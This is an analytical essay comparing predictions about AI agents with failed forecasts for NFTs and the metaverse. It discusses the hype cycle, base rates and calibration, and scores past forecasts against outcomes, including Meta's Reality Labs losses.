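# Predictions for AI agents compared with earlier claims about NFTs and the metaverse

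## The three technologies and the claims made for them

Companies and analysts have promoted non-fungible tokens (NFTs), the metaverse and AI agents, within a few years of one another, as large changes in how people use computers. An NFT is a unique entry on a blockchain, which is a database that many computers keep synchronized without a central operator. The entry records who holds the token and usually points to a digital item such as a picture. The metaverse is a proposed network of shared, persistent virtual worlds for work, play and trade. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.

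Enthusiasm for NFTs and the metaverse peaked in 2021 and early 2022, and most of the confident forecasts from those years failed. Attention has since moved to AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 publicly released agents, reports that more than twice as many papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

### What an NFT records

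NFTs usually follow Ethereum's *ERC-721 Non-Fungible Token Standard*, a specification for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Each program in effect keeps a table of token numbers and their owners' addresses. One function looks up a token's owner, and another moves the token to a new address. The token's number and the program's own address together uniquely identify the token on Ethereum.

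An NFT's image is usually stored outside the blockchain. The token typically has a web link to a small file that describes the item, and that file contains a second link to the image. ERC-721 makes the first link optional and allows it to change. It reports that putting the full description of every item on the blockchain was considered but rejected as "too expensive".

Any step in that chain can break. Wang, Gao and Wei (2022), in *Do NFTs' Owners Really Possess their Assets?*, followed the links for 6.2 million NFTs from 12,353 Ethereum contracts and could not reach the items behind a quarter of the contracts. About 77% of the tokens relied on 1,184 centralised storage sites. *Hidden Risks* (2024) reports a less severe problem in a different sample, with 32% of description files on centralised servers and 26% wholly on the blockchain, though it counted only the files and not the images.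 In April 2025, according to 404 Media's *NFTs That Cost Millions Replaced With Error Message*, a terms-of-service notice replaced the pictures for more than 19,000 tokens in a Nike-backed collection for a few hours. The notice came from Cloudflare, the web company serving the pictures, after the project's account moved to a free plan. Holders still had their tokens because the ownership records did not depend on that account.

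Busch (2022), in *Non-Fungible Tokens (NFTs)*, a briefing for the US Congress, explains that a buyer gets the token but no rights in the underlying item unless a separate contract grants them. An artist can sell 40 tokens of the same image, each unique as a token. Guadamuz (2021), in *Non-fungible tokens (NFTs) and copyright*, doubts that a token could transfer copyright even where the seller wants it to, since British law, for one, requires a written assignment signed by the owner. He also points out that anyone with the right tools can create a token for a work that belongs to someone else; the blockchain will then preserve the false claim just as it would a true one.

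Buyers often did not know this. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024), reporting on a joint study with the US patent office, acknowledged concerns that neither buyers nor sellers understood which rights a sale involved. According to *The IP of NFTs*, a summary by the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, the two offices defined an NFT as a token that gives its owner rights in, or access to, some asset, although ERC-721 does not require a token to provide either.

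### What the metaverse would have joined together

Games with millions of players, virtual-reality headsets and markets for digital goods all existed before 2021. The metaverse was the proposal to connect them. *The Metaverse* (Ball, 2020), an essay published before the boom, listed seven attributes. The metaverse would never pause or reset. Everyone would experience it live, with no cap on the number of users. It would have a working economy, span the physical and digital worlds, and include content from a very wide range of contributors. People could also carry their possessions between virtual worlds, so that a decorated gun from *Counter-Strike* would also work in *Fortnite*.

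By this standard nobody had built a metaverse, and Ball said explicitly that the technology did not exist. His example is a 2019 concert inside *Fortnite* that 11 million people attended. They were split among more than 100,000 copies of the event, which ran slightly out of sync and held at most 100 players each.

*Metaverse in Smart Cities* (2026) cites a report for which the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, had to reconcile 150 existing definitions of the metaverse. Mark Zuckerberg announced Facebook's change of name in Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021* (2021) and described the metaverse's defining quality as a feeling of being present with other people.

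The idea of portable possessions linked NFTs to the metaverse. The research firm Gartner (2022) reasoned that no single company would own the metaverse, and so expected its economy to run on digital currencies and NFTs. Zuckerberg's letter also mentions support for NFT projects. The two sets of forecasts therefore depended on each other, and anyone who counts them as two independent failures is probably counting some of the same mistake twice.

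### What separates an agent from a chatbot

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot gives an answer and a person decides what to do with it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to arrange an overseas holiday. The agent splits the goal into smaller tasks, makes a plan, and then carries out the long series of actions needed to arrange the trip.

Staufer and colleagues turned the distinction into four tests, and a system had to pass all of them to enter their index:

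- Autonomy: it does most of the work without continuous input, though it may still turn to the user for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: it accepts a high-level objective without step-by-step instructions, and reliably makes at least three tool calls on its own.
- Action on the world: it can change things on a computer, as well as read them, and it chooses its own tools.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

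*ASTELD* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds memory that lasts between interactions. It also separates agents from older business automation, which follows rules and is not built around a language model.

AI agents are not wholly different from other software. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) stresses that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, while the tools a user switches on determine what it can access. For example, ChatGPT can open a person's Google Drive only if that person has given it access. Of the 30 agents in the index, 12 are chat applications with tools. All 30 were products that the public could use by the end of 2025, though that doesn't show that they work well. Nobody could have compiled a similar list of products for the metaverse as Ball described it.

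### Capability, adoption and economic claims

Predictions about a technology come in at least three kinds, which arguments about hype tend not to distinguish. Capability claims are about what the technology will be able to do, adoption claims are about how many people or organisations will use it, and economic claims are about revenue, output or jobs.

Zuckerberg made all three kinds of claim in his letter. He wrote that people would be able to "teleport instantly as a hologram" to the office or a concert (capability). He hoped that within a decade the metaverse would reach a billion people (adoption) and host hundreds of billions of dollars of digital commerce (economic).

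Busch records NFT supporters' belief that a token would one day serve as the deed to a house, a capability claim that is both legal and technical. Forrester, another research firm, made an adoption claim in *Predictions 2023* that brands would turn that year from collectible NFTs to NFTs that unlock perks for loyal customers. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gave an economic claim in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2022) that NFT revenue could exceed $130 billion by 2030.

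The capability claim for agents is that they can book a holiday from a single request. The adoption claim is that firms will move from trying agents to relying on them. As a starting point, Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey also made an economic claim, that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of US economic value by 2030.

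Claims about what a technology can do need separating from claims about how many people will want it, because one can be right when the other is wrong. Someone who predicted in 2018 that strangers would be able to own and trade unique digital tokens with no central registry would have been correct. ERC-721 had already described a test of a contract that tracked 2<sup>128</sup> of them, far more than anyone could use. If the same person had predicted that trade in NFTs would keep growing through 2022, they would have been wrong. Forrester reported a 97% fall in trading volume over nine months. Demand had fallen sharply even though the software still worked just as well.

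There is a simple reason to expect more misses on adoption than on capability. An adoption claim usually needs the capability to arrive and then needs people to want it:

P(adoption) = P(capability) × P(adoption, given the capability)

If a product has an 80% chance of working, and a working product has a 30% chance of being adopted, the adoption claim has a 24% probability. If adoption then has an even chance of producing the expected revenue, the economic claim has a 12% probability. These figures are invented, and real cases are messier, since a crude product sometimes sells very well. But a forecaster who is justifiably confident about a product's capability can still be badly wrong to be as confident about its revenue.

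Predictions can also be wrong about timing. Ball notes that by the time Netflix began streaming, much of Hollywood knew television would move online, and that the hard part was predicting when and in what package.

### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a threshold, and a source that settles whether the threshold was met. People forget the source most often. A believer can always wait longer if the forecast has no date, and can count almost any outcome as a success if it has no threshold.

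Gartner's best-known metaverse forecast, that 25% of people would spend at least an hour a day there by 2026, shows why the definition matters. The forecast has a threshold and a date, although "by 2026" could mean the start or the end of the year. Gartner named no body to count the hours, and could hardly have done so without a settled definition. A teenager who plays *Fortnite* every evening might count under Gartner's wording, a "collective virtual shared space". Ball would not count her, because he does not consider a game to be the metaverse. Zuckerberg's figure of a billion people is similarly unclear, because "reach" could mean daily use or a single visit, and his decade does not end until October 2031.

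Forrester made a smaller claim that is easier to check. It predicted that at least three more big providers of workplace collaboration software, such as Google, Slack, Webex and Zoom, would add 3D metaverse-style features during 2023. "Metaverse-style" is somewhat vague, but anyone can go through the companies' product announcements and count how many added such features.

Market-size figures look more exact than any of these but are usually harder to score. The clearest example is the "total addressable market", the yearly revenue a product would earn if every customer it could possibly serve bought it. Because this is a ceiling, actual sales of a tenth of the figure do not refute it. McKinsey's $2.9 trillion figure has a date but is also hard to score, because it describes what agents could do, based on an estimate of how much work is automatable. Staufer and colleagues warn that such estimates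 are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

Even when analysts forecast actual sales, they may not agree on how to measure them. Grand View Research's *Non-fungible Token Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* (2022) put the NFT market at $211.72 billion in 2030, more than $80 billion above the GAO's threshold for the same year. But Busch found that estimates of the market's existing size already ranged from about $17 billion to over $44 billion a year. At Grand View Research's growth rate of 33.9% a year, a market grows a little over tenfold in eight years, so a starting figure of $17 billion would give about $176 billion in 2030, and $44 billion would give about $455 billion.

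Barbour (2023), writing for the research group Kagan, forecast that game publishers' revenue from NFTs tied to in-game items would rise from $3.64 billion in 2022 to $15.46 billion in 2027. This forecast is easier to check than a broader one because it is clear who receives the money and for what. However, the 2022 figure is Kagan's own estimate, so checking the forecast may also require Kagan's estimate for 2027.

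### Base rates and calibration

Scored forecasts can show how often claims of a certain kind come true. A reference class is the set of past cases someone compares with a new case, and the base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. Suppose large companies declared 20 technologies to be the next computing platform, and 4 of those technologies reached the promised number of users on time. The base rate would be 20%, which is a sensible first guess at the chance that the next such claim will come true, before looking at its particulars.

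The difficulty is choosing the class, which cannot be done by arithmetic. Suppose 10 other forecasts were about software already on sale when they were made, and 6 of them came true. The same new product may belong to both classes, so the first guess is 20% or 60% depending on which one the forecaster picks.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster assigns 80% to each of 50 claims and 40 come true, she is well calibrated. If only 25 do, she is overconfident, and a reader could reasonably lower her next 80% towards 50%. Calibration alone is of limited value, because someone who always gives the base rate can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely claims from unlikely ones. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, have to be well calibrated and make that distinction.

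People disagree about whether the failed forecasts for NFTs and the metaverse are evidence about AI agents, and how strong that evidence is. Those who group all three as technologies that companies with money at stake announced as the next big platform will start from a low base rate of success. Those who instead group agents with software that was already in use when the forecasts appeared will start from a higher rate and give the record of NFTs and the metaverse much less weight.

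## Theories of why promises run ahead of products

The best-known account of why confident forecasts so often run ahead of products is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, introduced in 1995. She adapted it from a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful. David Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about blockchains, complains that their advocates now use the cycle to excuse failure, since it seems to guarantee a recovery.

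### Gartner's five stages

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe the path of a typical technology:

1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts attention, usually when only laboratory prototypes exist.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: the first products are expensive and hard to use. Suppliers multiply, while most companies look into the technology without buying it.
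3. Trough of disillusionment: some early trials fail in public, the press turns negative, and many suppliers merge or close.
4. Slope of enlightenment: better products appear and companies learn where they help. At the start of this stage, well under 5% of the potential market has usually adopted the technology.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption begins, at roughly 30% of the target audience.

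Linden and Fenn expected most technologies to follow this path because people react in much the same way to any new technology. An ordinary technology takes five to eight years to follow it, and a "long-fuse" one, such as email, takes one or two decades. A few "fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, take two to four years and skip the peak and the trough.

### The curve as a sum of two others

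Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, analysed the hype cycle as a combination of two older ideas. Expectations rise and fall in a bell curve, while technical maturity follows an S-curve, climbing slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off. Gartner had no explicit mathematical model, and they urged it to adopt one.

Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, supplied one for technologies that grow out of scientific research. If the bell curve has a height of 1 and *x* is the number of years since its peak, their formula becomes:

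H(x) = 4e<sup>−rx</sup> / (1 + e<sup>−rx</sup>)² + M / (1 + e<sup>−r(x − d)</sup>)

The first term is expectation and the second is maturity. *M* is the level at which maturity settles, *r* sets how fast both curves move, and *d* is the delay in years between the peak of expectation and the midpoint of the S-curve. Campani and Vaglio drew their example with *M* at 0.5. Suppose also that *r* is 1 and the delay is six years:

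| Years from the peak | Expectation | Maturity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The total column has the familiar shape, with a peak, a trough after about four years and a plateau. For a technology that never matures, *M* is zero and the total equals the expectation column. At the peak, the totals for the two technologies differ by about 0.001. Two years after the peak they are 0.43 and 0.42, too close to tell apart in real data. The gap becomes obvious only around year six, when the total for the maturing technology has recovered to 0.26 and the other has fallen to 0.01.

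The curve gives no reason to expect a recovery until one has started. Gerard likewise complains that people invoke the cycle at the bottom of the trough, when they have no evidence that the technology will come back. Fosdick originally advised buyers to look for early users who could show that the technology had worked for them. In the formula, that means measuring the S-curve directly and ignoring the total.

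The trough also depends on the delay. With a delay of one year instead of six, the total falls from about 1.1 to its final level of 0.5 without dipping below it. A technology that matures soon after people get excited about it can therefore lose most of its publicity without going through a trough.

The heights of the two curves are set by convention. Campani and Vaglio used scientific papers to measure expectation and patents to measure maturity, and acknowledged that the two can't be compared directly. A plateau at half the height of the peak therefore doesn't mean half of the original promise came true.

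Fenn attributed the trough to the technology itself. In an interview quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022), she said it comes when "people realize that these things are harder than we thought they'd be". But enthusiasm can also collapse for reasons that have little to do with the product. *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2018) models expectation without technical progress. Favourable opinions flow into a shared pool, and experts keep taking out the oldest one to re-examine it. If it has been there for less than a set time, they put it back as fresh enthusiasm; otherwise it has turned sceptical and they discard it. As the pool grows, opinions stay in it longer, until a batch of them turns sceptical at about the same time and the pool empties quickly.

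The crash in this model comes from the delay in gathering information, which is a reason not to treat a collapse in enthusiasm as proof that a product is bad. However, the model's assumptions somewhat favour a crash, because opinions can turn from enthusiastic to sceptical but never back.

### How many technologies follow the curve

Most technologies probably don't follow the full hype cycle from excitement to disappointment to wide adoption. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) traced technologies through decades of Gartner's charts and estimated that perhaps a fifth did. About six in ten of the technologies that fell into disappointment did not recover.

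If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half of the set entered the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4). About 30% of the set fell in and stayed there. Web3, the plan for a blockchain-based internet that included NFTs, fell and has not recovered. The other half of the set never entered the trough. Cloud computing and social media, for example, grew steadily.

The Economist extended an earlier review, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Mullany, 2016), by a venture capitalist who had looked for a retrospective of Gartner's charts, found none and written his own. The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became commonplace; "emergent computing", which disappeared from public view; and speech recognition, which seemed almost ready but took decades longer. Gerard quotes Mullany's conclusion that the median technology does not obey the cycle. Mullany thought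 people believe in the cycle because they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites contrary evidence from a study by Kaivo-Oja (2020) of 151 emerging technologies, most of which passed through all five stages. "Most" is hard to reconcile with "a fifth", at least partly because hype has no standard measure. Gartner's analysts place each technology by consensus, so anyone who counts from Gartner's charts is partly counting the analysts' opinions. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it was "vibe-based data".

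Attempts to measure hype independently have given the model little support. Steinert and Leifer examined 46 technologies from Gartner's energy charts for 2003 to 2009. They compared the charts for three of them (tidal power, a type of coal gasification plant and solar panels) with counts of news articles and search requests, and were strongly critical of Gartner's method. Campani and Vaglio tested their formula on organic light-emitting diodes, the technology behind many phone screens. Research papers peaked and patents levelled off, roughly as the formula implies, but the combined curve had no trough.

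A technology can also disappear from the charts without having failed. Linden and Fenn point out that some technologies vanish as a category because manufacturers build them into other products, and that hype fades once millions of people use something. Counting every missing entry as a failure therefore overstates the number of failures.

Linden and Fenn allow for so many special cases that it is hard to imagine a technology whose history would count against the hype cycle. "Phoenix" technologies go through it repeatedly, "ghosts" work but find too little demand, and others become extinct before the plateau. In 2003 they listed video on demand as a ghost, but it has since become a normal way to watch television. They said that ghosts can re-emerge, but a buyer in 2003 could not tell from the chart which ones would.

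I therefore treat The Economist's figure of six in ten as a base rate with a wide margin of error. It is still more useful than the curve, which shows every technology in the trough recovering.

### Promises that work without being accurate

In the hype cycle model, overoptimism is a mistake that people later correct. Sociologists of expectations look instead at what a promise achieves when it is made. Wählisch (2026), in *The Metaverse is Dead. Long Live the Hype*, summarises their finding that promises lead organisations to commit money and staff, and that shared expectations help to attract allies and justify spending. Promises can have these effects whether or not they come true.

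Governments as well as companies responded to promises about the metaverse. South Korea adopted a government-wide metaverse strategy in 2022. Wählisch also cites a review by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which found 53 policies on immersive technology across 23 countries and the European Union. Governments introduced about 70% of them since 2020.

Venture capital gives founders a particular reason to exaggerate. *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future* (Hong, 2026) explains that venture funds depend on very large gains from their best investments, and so push start-ups to project extreme growth. Suppose one founder has an even chance of doubling a fund's money and otherwise loses it all. On average, the fund gets its money back. A second founder has a 5% chance of returning forty times the investment and otherwise returns nothing, for an average return of twice the investment.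 The fund should prefer the second founder, who has good reason to present the 5% outcome as the plan. The investment may be sensible, but anyone who reads such pitches as forecasts will be wrong 19 times out of 20.

Hong adds that predictions matter most when people make them, and that people have typically forgotten them by the time the predicted date arrives. A founder who has already raised the money may therefore face few consequences for having been wrong.

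This theory explains why promises are unreliable, but it applies to successful technologies too. Their promoters also needed money and allies. How much a promise should move a listener depends on how much more often it accompanies success than failure:

odds after the promise = odds before × P(promise, given success) / P(promise, given failure)

In an invented example, 20% of new technologies succeed, and promoters make confident promises for 95% of the successes and 95% of the failures. Because the promises are equally common in both groups, they don't change the probability, and a listener who hears a promoter claim a 90% chance of success should still estimate 20%. If only 60% of the successes but still 95% of the failures come with such promises, because some successes grow as quietly as cloud computing did, a promise lowers the probability to about 14%. A listener who ignores a promoter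 altogether ends up at the base rate of 20% and needs separate evidence to go lower.

Promises can also help make themselves true. Money raised on an exaggerated claim about AI agents still pays for engineers and computers, which may improve the agents. The money does less to create demand, so this effect is probably stronger for claims about what agents can do than for claims about how widely people will use them.

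### New names for old promises

Wählisch argues that backers of a disappointing technology often avoid accounting for their promises by renaming it. Headlines moved from "virtual reality" to "virtual worlds" and then to "the metaverse", which companies are now breaking up into "spatial computing", smart glasses and other labels. The expertise, investments and ambitions carry over to each new name, while people tend to forget the old promises. In a similar example from Hong, Google stopped selling its Glass headset to consumers in 2015, and Meta has since revived the basic idea in its Ray-Ban glasses.

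Renaming affects how many failures people count when working out a base rate. Someone who treats the metaverse as a new idea counts one failure, but at least two if they treat it as the latest version of a promise that Gartner was already making about virtual worlds in 2007. Wählisch's remedy is to follow the same companies and commitments from one label to the next.

Sometimes, though, a new name marks a real change. Wählisch accepts that the labels cover different technologies, such as virtual reality, which replaces a person's surroundings, and augmented reality, which adds information to them. People who refused to wear a heavy headset might still wear ordinary-looking glasses. An earlier failure should count against a new product to the extent that the cause of that failure remains.

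The term "agents" has stayed much the same while the technology has changed. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) describes an earlier boom in software agents. In 1996 the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that information-based companies that did not invest in agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a co-author conceded that the assumptions had been too optimistic. Interest revived in the 2000s with the Semantic Web, a plan to label web pages so that software could interpret them, and then faded again. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted that agents would take over the logic of business applications and that the applications would "collapse".

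Few people seem to remember the earlier waves of enthusiasm for software agents. Linden and Fenn listed intelligent agents in 2003 among their "phoenixes", technologies that repeatedly go through enthusiasm and disillusionment. Yet none of the 16 illustrated histories of AI that Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected showed software agents as a boom. Mullany blamed this kind of forgetting for people's faith in the hype cycle, and it makes the record of agents look better than it is.

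Pitkäranta and Hyvönen do not think the earlier disappointments prove anything about the current agents, and note that neural networks went through several hype cycles before their breakthrough in the 2010s. That is fair, although repeated failure is still some evidence. The agents planned for the Semantic Web needed people to describe data in a form that machines could interpret. Language models can work with ordinary text, which removes much of that obstacle. Companies are also reluctant to let software act on their behalf, and better language models remove only part of that obstacle.

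### Crashes that leave something useful behind

The work of Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological change, gives promoters of AI a more respectable argument than the hype cycle does. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she divides each of five industrial revolutions since the 1770s into two periods. In the first, installation, speculative investors pour money into new companies and infrastructure. A financial crash typically follows, and then comes deployment, when the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. On this view, investors can be badly wrong about profits and timing and still be right that the technology matters.

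The Economist describes two such cases. Investors in Victorian Britain created a bubble in railway shares, and after it burst the companies used the capital they had raised to finish connecting the country. In the 1990s futurologists predicted that everyone would do all their shopping online within a couple of years. They were much too early, and many of the companies whose shares they inspired people to buy no longer exist. The crash of 2000 brought down 135 large internet companies, but by then telecoms firms had laid the fibre-optic cables that today's internet uses.

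However, Perez started with revolutions that had already succeeded, so her account cannot show how likely a new technology is to succeed. One would expect a crash with either a railway or a fad. It also matters what investors' money bought. Railway track and fibre-optic cable remained useful after the crash. NFT buyers mostly paid the tokens' creators and one another, which left much less for a later industry to use. The AI boom falls between the two, since its buildings and power connections should last for decades but its chips will become outdated much sooner.

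Perez's account and The Economist's count suggest discounting predictions about AI agents in different ways. Someone confident that agents belong with the railways should mostly push back the promised dates and lower investors' expected returns, while someone unsure which group agents belong to should also lower the probability of success.

### AI agents at the peak

In September 2025 BigDATAwire reported that Gartner had placed AI agents just short of the peak of inflated expectations, and two to five years from the plateau. Gartner published a separate chart for agents on 2 April 2026, according to nocode.tech's *Gartner's 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Is Out*, which described the technology as "careening toward the Trough of Disillusionment". Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts agentic AI, meaning AI agents and the technology around them, at the peak.

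That placing is good evidence that people are paying a great deal of attention to agents. It is a weak guide to whether agents will succeed because, as Linden and Fenn explain, Gartner's analysts rely more on hype than on maturity when they place technologies early in the cycle. In the formula, too, the maturity term barely affects the total at the peak. Gartner itself does not treat the peak as a judgment of whether a technology will succeed. The summary of its podcast episode *The 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI* (2026) calls agentic AI probably the most hyped technology in enterprise computing, and its long-term potential "just as real".

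A technology's position on Gartner's hype cycle is also of little use for predicting timing. In August 2024 The Economist reported falling share prices and growing doubts about AI, and technologists were already explaining these as the cycle's trough. A year later Gartner placed agents on the climb towards the peak. Putting chatbots and agents on separate curves could reconcile the two accounts, but anyone could excuse a wrong prediction by starting a new curve.

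Gartner's adoption figures are more informative. In its survey of technology executives, 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years, the steepest planned adoption of any emerging technology in the survey. Linden and Fenn expected almost no adoption at the peak of the hype cycle, well under 5% at the start of the slope of enlightenment, and 30% at the plateau. By their standard, agents are more than halfway to the plateau's adoption level.

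Agents may be among the rare technologies, such as instant messaging, whose adoption takes off before or during the peak of hype. Another possibility is that "deployed" covers a lot of minor use. Gartner partly supports the second explanation, reporting that most deployments are narrow and that fully autonomous agents are not ready for most business uses. Both could be true, with agents for writing software well ahead of the rest. Linden and Fenn described a similar split in speech recognition in 2003, when the technology was on the "slope of enlightenment" in call centres but still in the "trough of disillusionment" on desktop computers.

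The executives' plans are also an adoption forecast, which Gartner can test by repeating the question in about two years with the same definition of "deployed". If 60% of organisations have deployed agents by then, adoption will be twice Gartner's threshold for the plateau. Many projects could still disappoint. Gartner separately expects companies to cancel many agent projects, and an organisation that cancels two and keeps a third would still count as having deployed agents.

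## Metaverse and NFT forecasts against what happened

The best-known metaverse forecasts whose deadlines have passed were wrong by a wide margin, and those still open are far behind schedule. In the earliest, from 2007, Gartner expected 80% of active web users to have a "second life" in a virtual world by the end of 2011, according to iTnews' *Most web users to have 'second life' by 2011*. In December 2021, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted that most virtual meetings would move from grids of video to a 3D space with avatars "within the next two or three years", according to Fortune's *Most office meetings will take place in the metaverse within 3 years* (2021). The same year, Mark Zuckerberg hoped the public would come to see Facebook as a metaverse company within five years, according to eMarketer's *Zuckerberg thinks Facebook will be a ‘metaverse’ company within five years*. McKinsey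 (2022) estimated that the metaverse could be worth up to $5 trillion by 2030.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, as iTnews reported: 80% of active web users have a virtual "second life" | April 2007 | End of 2011 | Missed |
| Gates: most virtual meetings happen in 3D with avatars | December 2021 | December 2024 | Missed |
| Zuckerberg: people see Facebook as a metaverse company | 2021 | 2026 | Missed |
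| Gartner: 25% of people spend an hour a day in the metaverse | February 2022 | End of 2026 at the latest | Almost certainly missed |
| Gartner: 30% of organisations have products ready for the metaverse | February 2022 | End of 2026 at the latest | Too vague to score |
| McKinsey: up to $5 trillion in value | June 2022 | 2030 | Not due; far behind |
| Zuckerberg: the metaverse reaches a billion people | October 2021 | October 2031 | Not due; depends on the definition |

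### Forecasts whose dates have passed

Gartner's 2007 forecast covered any virtual world, not only Second Life, which the company Linden Lab had opened in 2003. In *Gartner Gets an Avatar*, Walk (2007) did not think the headline was hyperbole, given how fast Gaia Online and Club Penguin were growing. Walk was hardly neutral, having coined the name Second Life while at Linden Lab. More than two billion people were online by 2011, so for the forecast to be right, over 1.6 billion of them had to have a virtual self. Writers Write's *Gartner Says 50 Million in Virtual Worlds by 2011* (2007) compared the forecast with a figure of 50 to 60 million from the technology site GigaOm, which is about a thirtieth of 1.6 billion.

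Better information was available soon afterwards. A 2008 press release from the research firm Strategy Analytics, which bnconcepts (2008) reposted, reported that Second Life had 12 million registered accounts but only about a million active users. Across virtual worlds, fewer than 10% of registered users became active. Strategy Analytics was itself optimistic, and expected registrations to approach a billion by 2017, with 27% of them active. That would be about 270 million active users, a sixth of the number Gartner's forecast required by 2011.

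Gates's forecast failed even though people could already hold meetings as avatars in 2021. They mostly kept using video, and experiments on working in headsets help explain why. Microsoft closed AltspaceVR, its social virtual-reality service, in March 2023. Meta closed Workrooms, its virtual-reality meeting product, in February 2026, according to GReverse's *Meta's Shocking U-Turn* (2026).

Besides Gates's forecast, readers in 2021 had two others. Thier (2021), in *How to run a meeting in the metaverse*, asked a business-school professor and a metaverse consultant, who both thought the metaverse would take about ten years to become the main place for virtual meetings. That puts the date at about 2031, so they may still be right. Fortune's headline also exaggerated Gates's claim, changing "most virtual meetings" to most office meetings.

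Despite the forecast that Facebook would become a metaverse company, advertising brought in 98% of Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and glasses, brought in 0.7%. Zuckerberg's statement with those results is about AI and does not mention the metaverse.

Gartner's 2022 forecast, which has a few weeks left to run, requires a quarter of the world's population, or about 2.1 billion people, to be using the metaverse. Roblox, a platform on which people build and play one another's games, had 151.5 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, who spent an average of almost three hours a day there. Even if all of them count, they are only 7% of the forecast number. The total would get close to two billion only if it included ordinary phone games, which few people in 2022 would have called the metaverse.

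Gartner's advice to clients was much better than its headline percentages, and a company that followed only the advice would have lost very little. In 2007 Gartner told most companies to limit their spending until virtual worlds matured, and its analyst Steve Prentice expected significant commerce only in niches. In 2022 it again warned against investing heavily in any one metaverse, because it was too early to know which investments would last.

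A delay factor, the actual time to an event divided by the predicted time, is one way to describe these misses. Gates predicted three years and five have passed, so his factor is at least 1.7. For Gartner's 2007 forecast it is at least 4.2. Both factors will keep growing until the predicted event happens, and if it never happens, no correction to the date would have been large enough. A reader in 2021 who doubled Gates's three years would have expected virtual meetings to change by the end of 2027. That also looks unlikely with Meta and Microsoft closing products, so the reader needed to lower the probability of the change as well as push back its date.

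### Forecasts still open

McKinsey's $5 trillion figure is an upper limit on the metaverse's potential value, so a low total in 2030 would not strictly refute it. E-commerce made up more than half of it, at $2.6 trillion. The next largest sectors in McKinsey's announcement were virtual learning at $270 billion, advertising at $206 billion, and gaming at $125 billion. Of these, only gaming already had a large paying audience for virtual worlds, and it made up 2.5% of the total. Nearly all of the forecast therefore depended on people doing new things in virtual worlds. Even if the 2025 value were $100 billion, a generous assumption, it would have to more than double every year to reach $5 trillion in 2030.

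McKinsey supported its case with investment figures and executives' expectations. Its slide deck *Value creation in the metaverse* (2022) put metaverse investment at about $120 billion in 2022, of which $90–100 billion was mergers and acquisitions. Most of that was Microsoft's planned $69 billion purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard, whose value lay mainly in ordinary games such as *Call of Duty*. Venture capital and private equity, which are closer to a bet on new virtual worlds, came to $5–10 billion.

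According to the same slides, 25% of executives expected the metaverse to bring in more than 15% of corporate revenue within five years, or by 2027. Surveys like this call for caution because the executives presumably knew their own businesses well but were being asked about customers who did not yet exist.

Zuckerberg may be able to claim his billion people if the metaverse is defined loosely. Meta counts access by phone or computer as well as by headset, and includes "familiar 2D experiences", so Roblox and *Fortnite* are arguably part of the metaverse already. Together with similar games, they may reach several hundred million people a month. Meta is nowhere near a billion under the narrower definition that most people took from his letter, in which people feel present together in connected worlds.

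### Reality Labs and Horizon Worlds

Meta's accounts give the best long record of what the metaverse cost and earned, but they are an imperfect measure because its Reality Labs division covers all of the company's virtual- and augmented-reality products, including smart glasses. The table combines Meta's annual results, its quarterly figures for 2026, and the losses that Fortune (2023) reported for 2021 and 2022.

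| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.27 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 2022 | $2.16 billion | $13.7 billion |
| 2023 | $1.90 billion | $16.1 billion |
| 2024 | $2.15 billion | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $2.21 billion | $19.2 billion |
| January–September 2026 | $1.28 billion | $12.8 billion |

Over the whole period, Reality Labs earned about $12 billion and spent about $102 billion, or $8.50 for every dollar of revenue. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put total losses since late 2020 at about $88 billion by the end of June. They reached roughly $92 billion by the end of the third quarter.

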